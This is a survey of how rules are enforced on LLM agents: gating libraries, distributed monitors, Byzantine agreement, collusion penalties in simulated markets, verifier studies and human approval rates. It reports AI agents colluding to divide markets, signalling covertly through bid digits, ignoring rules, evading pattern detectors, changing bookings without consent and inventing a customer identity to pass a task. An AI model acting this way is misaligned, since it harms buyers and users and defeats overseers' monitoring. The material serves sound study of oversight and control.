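Concordat, Sikaroudi's open-source library, applies a protocol to one language-model agent by changing which tools the model can choose. For example, a refund agent starts with only an identity check. If the customer passes, the agent receives a tool to propose a refund. It can then ask for approval, which only a person can grant. Like a shield that masks unsafe actions, Concordat limits the options before the model chooses. It also rejects any invalid call the model still attempts.

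The library checks each protocol before use. Every state must have a path to an end state, so the rules alone cannot trap the agent. When a developer extends an existing agent, Concordat compares the new protocol with the old one and rejects it if it allows a shortcut, such as an instant refund without approval.

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The airline requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The simulated customers at first refused to say it and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". They said yes only if the agent asked again.

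| Model | Runs with an unconfirmed change, rules in the prompt | Runs with an unconfirmed change, Concordat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, since Concordat's gate and the test for violations both check for the same words. How often the agents broke the rule without the gate is more informative. Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke it in 50 tasks with cooperative customers, so a test with only such customers would have missed the problem. In the first round with Claude Haiku 5.5, the benchmark's own scoring still gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as expected.

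Searching for the word "yes" is a poor test of consent because it would treat "yes, but not that one" as permission. Sikaroudi recommends a button instead. The guarantees also depend on the library's own code. An early version accepted negative budgets, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative one.

The experiment covers one agent and its customer. Sikaroudi names protocols shared by several agents and people as future work.

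### Monitoring without a global clock

Bollig's Causal Past Logic is a language for writing rules for groups that have no central log of events. An agent can evaluate these rules from what it could know at that moment. Like FORGE's event graph, the logic uses the happens-before order, but each agent's monitor keeps its own view.

In the main example, a test runner and a security agent examine a change to a program, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge only if

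- the tests have passed, with no later failure visible to the committer,
- the security agent has cleared the change, with no later critical problem visible, and
- both results concern the version that is now up for merging.

Each monitor stores, for every other agent, the number of that agent's events it has information about. Every message carries the sender's counts and its latest information about the facts in the rules. The receiver compares these counts with its own and keeps the newer information about each agent.

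Suppose the report of passed tests covers the test runner's first four events, and a later report of a failure covers its first seven. If the security result is good, the committer decides as follows.

| Reports received, in order | Known events of the test runner | Visible test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none | block |
| pass | 4 | passed | merge |
| pass, failure | 7 | failed | block |
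| failure, pass | 7 | failed | block |

In the last row, the older report arrives late, but it cannot replace the newer information because 4 is less than 7.

Bollig proves that each monitor always evaluates the rule correctly on the events visible to its agent, and has checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The guarantee does not cover events the agent cannot yet see. If the failure report is on its way when the committer decides, the committer follows the rule and merges a faulty change. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the committer wait until the test runner confirms that it has finished testing this version.

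The theorem also assumes that monitors update their records correctly and pass them on unaltered. A company that runs its own monitor could change it to report "passed" for every test. Agents that cannot trust each other's reports need a protocol that still works when some reports are falsified.

### Agreement when some members lie

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting honest members of a group to adopt the same value when others may behave arbitrarily, for instance by telling different members different things. Around 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport determined when a solution exists. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the result for groups in which everyone can reliably message everyone else and all act in rounds. An algorithm that guarantees exact agreement among n agents, f of them faulty, exists if and only if

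n ≥ 3f + 1.

Ten agents can tolerate three arbitrary failures, while nine can tolerate only two. Exact agreement despite f failures also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

Three agents are too few to tolerate even one failure. Suppose agent 1 announces a value. Agent 2 hears 0, but agent 3 claims it heard 1. Either agent 1 told them different values or agent 3 is lying, and agent 2 cannot tell which.

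Adding a fourth agent resolves this. If agent 3 is lying, agent 2 has two reports of 0, from agents 1 and 4, and one report of 1, so it adopts the majority value. If agent 1 is lying and sent 0 to agents 2 and 4 but 1 to agent 3, then after agents 2, 3 and 4 exchange what they heard, each has the same list (0, 0 and 1), so they all adopt 0.

The bound applies to messages without digital signatures. With signatures, agent 3 could no longer misreport what agent 1 had sent.

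This theorem makes no assumptions about the f faulty agents, which may be hostile and work together, but it requires the other n − f agents to follow the algorithm. It therefore covers fewer groups than the enforcement claim, which holds for every combination of policies. A language model that has only been told to cooperate may not follow the algorithm.

### Can language-model agents agree?

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. To succeed, all honest agents had to hold the same number, one that an honest agent had started with, and at least two thirds of the whole group had to vote to stop within 50 rounds.

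With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and success became less common as groups grew. Warning the agents that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. With hostile agents present, most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely stopped on an invalid result.

Anand and Pappas tested whether ordinary code could help. They gave a similar task to 15 honest agents, based on a small Llama model (3 billion parameters), and added hostile agents that proposed very high or very low numbers. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, a filter removed the f highest and f lowest. For example, if f = 1 and the proposals are 0, 21, 22, 24, 25 and 50, the filter removes 0 and 50.

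| Hostile agents | Largest number the classical bound allows | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 17 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 6 of 19 | 30% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only ten runs. Both groups were well within the classical bound, so the failures without the filter happened because the agents did not carry out a suitable algorithm.

The perfect scores are not a guarantee, because the theorem for such filters assumes that honest agents calculate their next value by a fixed rule, and here a language model still chose it. Anand and Pappas also acknowledge that a cleverer opponent could propose numbers within the honest agents' range, which the filter would keep. Both studies used small models, so larger ones might agree more often. A designer who needs the classical guarantee can run the whole agreement algorithm as ordinary code and let each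 model supply only its starting value.

### Copies of one model

The number f is an assumption about how many agents will fail. If ten agents fail independently, each with a 5% chance, the probability that more than three fail is about 0.1%. If the ten are copies of one model and the same confusing input misleads them all, that probability rises to 5%. In those cases all ten fail, and no agreement algorithm can help because no correct agents are left.

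The agents may all agree on a wrong answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts even honest agents as faulty if their models are weak.

Mixing models should reduce shared errors, but the bound allows only two failures among nine agents. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, used up to nine worker agents based on models that included the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. If nine agents come from two families, at least five belong to the same one, and a weakness common to that family would exceed the limit. Jo and Park simulated faults by inserting advertisements into answers and changing numbers, which tests resistance to agents made faulty on purpose but does not measure how often similar models fail together.

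### What do current agent protocols check?

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine protocols in active use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed mainly by Anthropic, connects agents to tools and data. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both define message formats, so software can reject malformed requests.

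Agent protocols differ in how much of an interaction they record. In Sander and colleagues' classification, the core of MCP keeps no record of a session, so a rule such as "check identity before paying a refund" needs a record somewhere else. A2A groups messages into tasks that continue over several exchanges. Designers can attach rules about the order of steps to these tasks, but someone still has to write and enforce them.

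An agent that uses A2A describes itself in an "Agent Card", which it can publish on its own website or in a central registry. A correctly formatted card can still contain false claims about what the agent does.

Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and ways to enforce policies were largely missing across all nine protocols. Whoever builds a system on these protocols therefore has to supply most of the guarantees an electronic institution offers. Their classification does not cover authentication, so it doesn't compare how reliably the protocols establish who sent a message. Two of the nine, Agora and ANP, let agents negotiate message formats while they run, and the rules agents write for themselves may leave out ones the operator wants.

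For purchases, a protocol can require a spending mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy and for how much. If a user signs a mandate for running shoes up to 120 dollars, a seller's software can check some conditions exactly.

| Question | Can the protocol check it? |
|---|---|
| Did the holder of the user's key sign this mandate? | yes |
| Is the price at most 120 dollars? | yes |
| Has another agent already used the mandate? | only with a record that all sellers share |
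| Are these the shoes the user wanted? | only as far as the mandate describes them |
| Did the user understand the mandate? | no |

The question about earlier use raises the same problem as the five payments to one supplier. If five agents hold copies of the mandate and each buys a pair for 120 dollars from a different seller, every signature and price is valid, but the user pays 600 dollars.

### Valid messages and acceptable outcomes

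Designers can sometimes prevent an unacceptable outcome by making the message that causes it invalid. In the refund protocol, they could add a warehouse agent and allow "accepted" only after the warehouse has sent "jacket returned". A shop agent then can't grant a refund before that message arrives. But the protocol doesn't guarantee that the jacket was returned, because the warehouse agent may send the message by mistake or in return for a bribe. The protocol can require evidence, such as a scan of the parcel, but each piece of evidence adds another component to the trusted base.

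Rules about single messages are less useful when every message is acceptable on its own. Suppose two sellers take turns winning a weekly auction, each deliberately bidding too high every other week. Every bid has the right format, comes from a registered seller and arrives on time, so such rules can't separate these bids from honest ones.

The sellers can arrange this without a private channel. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that prices, quantities and timing can carry signals. If sellers may bid any whole number of dollars, the last two digits can carry one of 100 messages, such as "your turn next week". The auction can close this channel by accepting only multiples of 100, but the sellers could still signal through the size or timing of their bids. An operator who suspects such an arrangement can look for patterns across many bids and penalise the sellers afterwards.

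## Can monitoring and penalties prevent collusion between agents?

Firms can collude over production as well as over bids. A gate can't stop this, just as it can't stop the two sellers who take turns winning an auction, because neither scheme involves a forbidden act. A firm that makes 60 units of one product and none of another may be leaving the second market to a rival in return for a favour, or it may just be better at making the first product.

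The operator can instead detect suspicious patterns over many rounds and penalise the agents. Unlike regimentation, this works only if the agents respond to penalties.

### When does a penalty deter?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare what an agent gains from colluding with what it can expect to lose. Let Δπ be the extra profit from collusion, p the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S the expected size of that penalty. Their condition for deterrence is

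pS ≥ Δπ.

If both sides are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer either course, so it expects to lose by pursuing a gain of 10 only when p times S exceeds 10.

| Penalty | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Net gain from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | −2 |
| 50 | 25% | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 5 |

The gain and the penalty have to cover the same period. If agents gain 10 in every round and the operator acts only every five rounds, they gain 50 before it acts, and a 25% chance of losing 50 no longer deters them.

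Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence. If honest agents have a probability q of receiving the penalty, honesty costs them qS on average, and the condition becomes

(p − q)S ≥ Δπ.

Suppose an agent gains 10 by colluding and the penalty is 30. If a colluding agent is penalized with probability p = 50% and an honest agent with probability q = 20%, their expected losses are 15 and 6. Colluding adds only 9 to the expected loss, so the agent still does better by colluding, even though its expected penalty of 15 is more than its gain.

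### A market with two firms and two products

To test penalties, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a market from an earlier experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. It follows the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Two language models each run a firm that can make products A and B. The price of each product is

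P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the two firms' total output of that product. In the main version, A costs firm 1 40 per unit and firm 2 50, and the costs for B are the other way round. The agents play 50 rounds without knowing how many there will be. They see recent market data and keep notes for themselves, but cannot communicate.

The benchmark for competition is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. Here each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800 per round, about 356 more.

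In a run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its equilibrium level. Lin and colleagues tested six models. Many of them divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers.

Lin and colleagues observe that agents stayed out of markets they had left, although returning would have raised their short-term profits. They infer that the agents expected retaliation. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it suggested that making little or none of a product could be justified. Notes from one Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent also show it considering a return to a market it had left.

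### The public ladder of sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that someone might monitor them. In the third, a separate program could penalise them.

The penalties follow a public graph. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". Other arrows lead back to "active" when a sanction expires or the firm changes its behaviour. Two components apply the graph:

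- The Oracle turns market data into cases. It is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, not a language model. It looks for firms that change output sharply in the same direction, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product.
- The Controller applies penalties. It can make only the moves that the graph allows, and it records each one in a permanent log.

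Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A suspended firm cannot produce anything for a fixed number of rounds. Firms can reduce a fine with credits earned for improved behaviour. Before every round, both firms receive a notice with their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover.

The deterrence condition determines how reliable the Oracle has to be. A firm earning 1,800 from a divided market would lose 630 to the lowest fine. To deter the firm from dividing the market for a gain of 356, the chance of a fine in each round would have to exceed 56%. With the middle fine it would have to exceed 26%, and with the highest 20%. A program with access to every quantity can plausibly reach these probabilities if it checks for the right pattern.

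### What happened to market division

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. These six configurations gave 90 runs per condition, and the researchers graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe).

| Measure | No governance | Written prohibition | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
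| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If penalties had no effect, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. The written prohibition gave no reliable improvement. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

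The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect at about round 5. Agents often seem to have begun dividing the market, then changed course after a sanction.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fixed the rules before collecting these runs, so they could not adjust the penalties to fit the results. But they were evaluating their own framework, and had used pilot runs to choose its settings based on how well those settings reduced severe market division.

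### Does a lower tier mean less collusion?

The tier combines two measures, both relative to the equilibrium. One is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which rises when one firm dominates a product. The other is how unevenly a firm splits its output between products. The Oracle uses the same two measures to detect violations, so the system fines agents for the pattern that the experiment counts as collusion. Agents could reduce that pattern without competing harder.

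The formulas for Lin and colleagues' market show how much the tier can differ from the effect on buyers. In each row below, both firms follow the same plan.

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (equilibrium) | 63.33 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 70.00 | 1,500 | 0 |

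According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents in Lin and colleagues' original runs often settled on outputs near 80 and 5. The tier labels this severe collusion, although buyers pay less than at the equilibrium and the firms earn slightly less. If both firms produce 30, they raise the price as high as if they had divided the market, yet the tier shows no evidence of collusion. The Oracle might still flag them because their outputs are identical.

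Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not include prices or consumer surplus in their main comparison. Profits were 16% lower with penalties than without governance, but the fines may account for part of the difference. The experiment is good evidence that the institution reduced market division, but much weaker evidence that buyers benefited.

High prices also don't show whether the agents punish each other for cutting prices. Tran and Yu (2026) test for this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two versions. In a cartel, the rival should respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

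In one experiment, small language models were trained against different opponents, and then each model was paired with itself. Models trained against an opponent that copied their prices kept prices high but did not respond to a 10% cut, so cutting prices was profitable. Some models trained against an opponent that often undercut them earned the same profits but matched the cut, which made it unprofitable. This happened in only four of nine training runs. Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested without training them on pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts.

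If agents overcharge because they misread the market, better information may work where a fine would not. But the test for this requires copying the market, which isn't possible for most live markets.

### Fines, notices and exclusion

In the penalty condition, agents faced fines and also received notices advising them to diversify their products. Agents under the written prohibition received no such feedback on their status. No condition used the notices without the fines, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

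*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) varies the penalty and its explanation separately, though not in a market. Two agents repeatedly check pieces of code and then accept or reject each other's work. Under one rule, an agent may accept work only if it has received the complete record of the other's checks, but the record is always too long to send. Accepting correct work earns 10 points, so pairs learn to ignore the rule.

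Once this habit had formed, Cahyono deducted 10 points for every acceptance that broke the rule, so such an acceptance could at best break even. The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents still accepted.

| Model | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with an audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

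The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any model. Naming the violation produced a clear drop in collusion only for GPT-6-Luna. The deterrence condition does not account for whether an agent connects the penalty with its action, which seems to have mattered a great deal here. Cahyono used only 15 saved histories per model, all from pairs that had already colluded, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is.

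Removing the cause was more effective. When Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete records, two of the models accepted none of 45 pieces of deliberately faulty work, and the third accepted two.

Excluding an offender may not end collusion either. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a fresh one based on a different model and kept the reward, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. In the Cournot market, which has only two firms, suspending one also gives the other a monopoly until the suspension ends.

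### A larger market

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that studies of collusion often use only two agents and fixed rules. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) adapted the Oracle and Controller to a barter market with 18 agents, all based on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods, needs the other two, and can cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. During each run, the researchers added up to 16 programs that always cheated.

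| Arrangement | Total benefit to honest agents |
|---|---|
| Mediator carries out trades for agents that choose it | 1,556 |
| Oracle and Controller with fines | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Agents pay to file complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Fines produced slightly more benefit than communication alone and the most equal distribution of the eight arrangements tested. The mediator did better than fines. If both sides use it, neither can cheat, so it works by regimentation instead of penalties. The two schemes in which agents had to pay to get others punished did worse than no formal mechanism.

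Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the small advantage of fines could be due to chance. Their experiment also concerns cheating, which is visible in a single trade. It therefore tests whether the ladder of sanctions works in a larger group, but not whether the Oracle can detect collusion in such a group.

### Identity, ledgers and market design

In these experiments, the operator knows which agent made each decision, has a complete record, and can make every agent pay its fines. An open market may lack these advantages. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what agents would need to trade on a much larger scale. They describe a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. Such an economy cannot be completely sealed off and still be of any value to people. Agents can also make thousands of decisions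 in an instant, so people have to set up the safeguards beforehand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise a related proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*, also by Tomašev and colleagues. It combines several measures, which affect different parts of the deterrence condition:

- Lasting cryptographic identities keep S high, because an agent cannot easily escape a penalty by changing its name.
- Permanent records of transactions raise p, because they preserve evidence.
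- Market design can lower Δπ by making collusion less profitable.
- Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, can make some breaches impossible.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) draw further measures from the way people fight cartels. One is leniency for the first member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by reporting a cartel to the European Commission. A platform could spare the first agent that reports a collusive arrangement from penalties, giving each member a reason to betray the others. Sealed bids can also help, because cartel members cannot immediately see who has broken an agreement.

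Idowu and colleagues also suggest mixing agents based on different models, and cite evidence that this reduces collusion. But in the Cournot experiment, mixed pairs divided the market about as much as pairs based on the same model.

Most of these measures are proposals, but Idowu and colleagues report one test of penalties. Chica and colleagues (2024) found that collusion between simple learning programs fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. The penalty was part of the programs' learning rule, so they could not ignore it the way the agents in Cahyono's experiment did.

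Penalties are also difficult to assign when several models arrive at high prices without an agreement, because it is hard to establish which agent, training choice or company is responsible. The Oracle avoids this problem by basing penalties on a firm's pattern of production, whatever the reason for it. This rule is easy to apply, but it may also penalise a firm that specialises for an honest reason.

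Penalties are limited in practice by how easily agents can change identities. Owners can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost. Suppose collusion gains an agent 10 and the fine is 50, but a new identity costs only 5. The agent can avoid the fine by abandoning its old identity and still gain 5, so even certain detection does not deter it. A deposit paid in advance would prevent this, because the operator already holds the money. Cahyono cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which such deposits reduced collusion.

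Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Agents trained on similar data may behave alike without coordinating, and some coordination, such as sharing a delivery route, benefits everyone. A detector that treats all similar behaviour as suspicious raises q, the chance that an honest agent is fined, and may discourage agents from cooperating at all. To set a better threshold, the operator has to know what honest competition would look like, which may be unclear in a new kind of market.

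Finally, agents may learn which patterns lead to penalties and avoid only those. In the Cournot experiment, firms can qualify for relief once the HHI is 0.65 or lower, which still allows one firm to hold 77% of a market. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits to make detection harder to predict. Audits would also have to cover prices and total output. Otherwise, agents could satisfy the rules on market shares by each making 30 units of both products, and buyers would still pay 70.

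## What does enforcement cost in task success, speed and human attention?

Enforcement can harm agents that do nothing wrong, for example by fining a firm that specialises for an honest reason. A gate can also block permitted actions, cause repeated retries, or leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task. In a group, agents may end up waiting for each other, and local shields sometimes rule out good joint actions. Experiments have found different overall effects, and in some of them blocking helped agents complete more tasks.

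### False blocks, retries and dead ends

If a gate wrongly blocks a share q of permitted actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task with n permitted actions runs into at least one false block is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks its programming agent's riskier tool calls in place of the user. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a task with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds another way after a false block, so the result is one retry.

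The classifier's fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first stage flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Retrying after a block helps only if there is a permitted way to do the task. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, the agent should refuse, and further attempts waste time. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no one to ask, it ends the run.

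### A deadlock without a violation

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on a trade. The buyer's company has a gate that blocks payment until the goods arrive, and the seller's company has a gate that blocks shipment until the money arrives.

| Buyer's gate | Seller's gate | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| none | no shipment before payment | the buyer pays, then the seller ships |
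| no payment before delivery | none | the seller ships, then the buyer pays |
| no payment before delivery | no shipment before payment | nothing |

Both rules are safety properties, and a trace in which nobody pays or ships satisfies both, so the monitors report no violation even though the trade never happens. Combining halting monitors can't cause a safety violation, but it can make the goal unreachable. The companies could solve this with an escrow service that holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, if the seller's gate accepts money in escrow as payment.

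Other deadlocks depend on timing. Suppose two agents each need to edit files A and B together, and a gate lets only one agent at a time hold each file. If agent 1 takes A while agent 2 takes B, each waits forever for the other's file. Requiring both agents to take A first prevents this.

A shield does not automatically prevent deadlock, because it may let agents wait forever if waiting keeps the system safe. Designers can make avoiding deadlock a safety property by defining deadlock as a bad state, as Adalat and colleagues did for trains. The shield then needs a model of how the agents can block one another.

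### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the finding that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself lead to safe task completion. The finding comes from one study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The study used 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations on τ-bench, covering 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

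In the basic version, the model called tools directly. In the version with the strictest checks, the same model also planned each step and checked the proposed action against the company's rules. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went ahead anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of conversations with a verifier.

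| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed within the rules, no verifier | Completed within the rules, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden tool calls, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks within the rules with or without it. Safe completion was the same or slightly higher with the verifier in all four comparisons, so the figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' reading that enforcement reduces it.

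The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this and the agent received full marks. The verifier would probably not have stopped the lookup, because its instructions were to approve every search for a customer's identity.

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover after a block. However, conversations with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for conversations with no rejection or other error. Both figures include successes that broke the rules. Most failures therefore seem to happen because the agents are weak, and blocking seems to add few more.

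The extra computation is clearer. Agents with a planner and verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The planner accounts for some of that increase, so checking alone adds less. FORGE, which uses exact rules, lengthened the average trial in the drug-safety system by about 13%. Dantas and colleagues found no measurement of the delay added by five of six enforcement systems, and none of the studies they reviewed reported the effect on total task time. They give the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated its figures.

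### When blocking raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that checks can help an agent succeed. They studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's rules forbid it. If an agent wrongly cancels a booking, the task has failed but the tool reports no error. Of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini, 78% were silent in this way.

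The checks are short programs that compare a proposed change with the database before it takes effect. With four checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a second set of 750 runs per condition, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something.

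The researchers also compared each block with the correct solution to the task.

| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record it is changing? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the rules? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change leave the number of passengers alone? | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage check was exact code too, but it encoded the rule badly, so 40 of the 42 actions it blocked should have been allowed.

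The agent did not always recover after being blocked. In one task, it kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. The checks returned a reason for each block, so some of the benefit may come from those explanations rather than the blocking itself. The researchers also wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, so the results may be worse on new ones.

### Checks with no significant effect

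*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested checks on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in 2,160 conversations with GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In 11.1% of conversations without checks, agents changed data when they should have changed nothing (19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail tasks).

A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each proposed change. One set-up only recorded the judge's objections, and another asked the agent to revise but eventually let the change through. A third could block the change and end the conversation. Im compared this third set-up with no checks and found no statistically significant effect for either model in either domain.

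In retail tasks with GPT-4.1, seventeen outcomes that were correct without checks became wrong with them, while four changed from wrong to correct. Im traced two failures to the shortened record that the checking model received. In one, a customer made a legitimate request to change an order, but the checking model rejected the change five times because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a tool result, and the record kept only the first 800 characters. In retail, 59.4% of tool results exceeded this limit, but Im did not measure how much of the overall result the shortening explains.

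### Why do the results differ?

| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the checking | the agent's own model | ordinary code | a small language model with a shortened record |
| After repeated rejections | the last proposal goes ahead | the forbidden change stays blocked | the change stays blocked in one of three set-ups |
| What counts as success | correct final data and no violation on the way | correct final data | data changes only when the task requires it |

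How much a check helps depends on the task, because it can only prevent errors that agents would otherwise make. Airline tools carry out forbidden requests, but many retail tools already refuse them, which leaves checks less to prevent. When Reddy and colleagues added checks to eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. FORGE's gain was larger on airline tasks than on retail tasks, which fits this pattern.

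Task success under enforcement depends on the model, because a blocked agent has to find a permitted alternative. The small models in the verifier-tax study completed few tasks even without a verifier. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with Reddy and colleagues' checks, although they did not repeat that test.

The same conversation can pass or fail depending on how it is scored. The agent that invented "John Doe" succeeds if only the final data counts, but fails if every step has to follow the rules. A language model used as the judge misses other errors. In Im's study, such a judge passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed for wrong final data or missing actions. It also passed both conversations in which a faulty check had stopped a legitimate request. A company that relied on this judge could fail to notice whether a check was helping or doing harm.

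The three studies differ in several of these respects at once, so they cannot show how much each contributes. The evidence for a benefit is strongest for exact checks on tools that would otherwise make forbidden changes.

### How carefully do people review requests?

Many systems pause an agent until a person approves its action, which makes that person part of the trusted base. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at some kinds of request.

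In a controlled test, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

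The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since more than 80% of testers approved the command even early on. The testers also had less to lose than they would in their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

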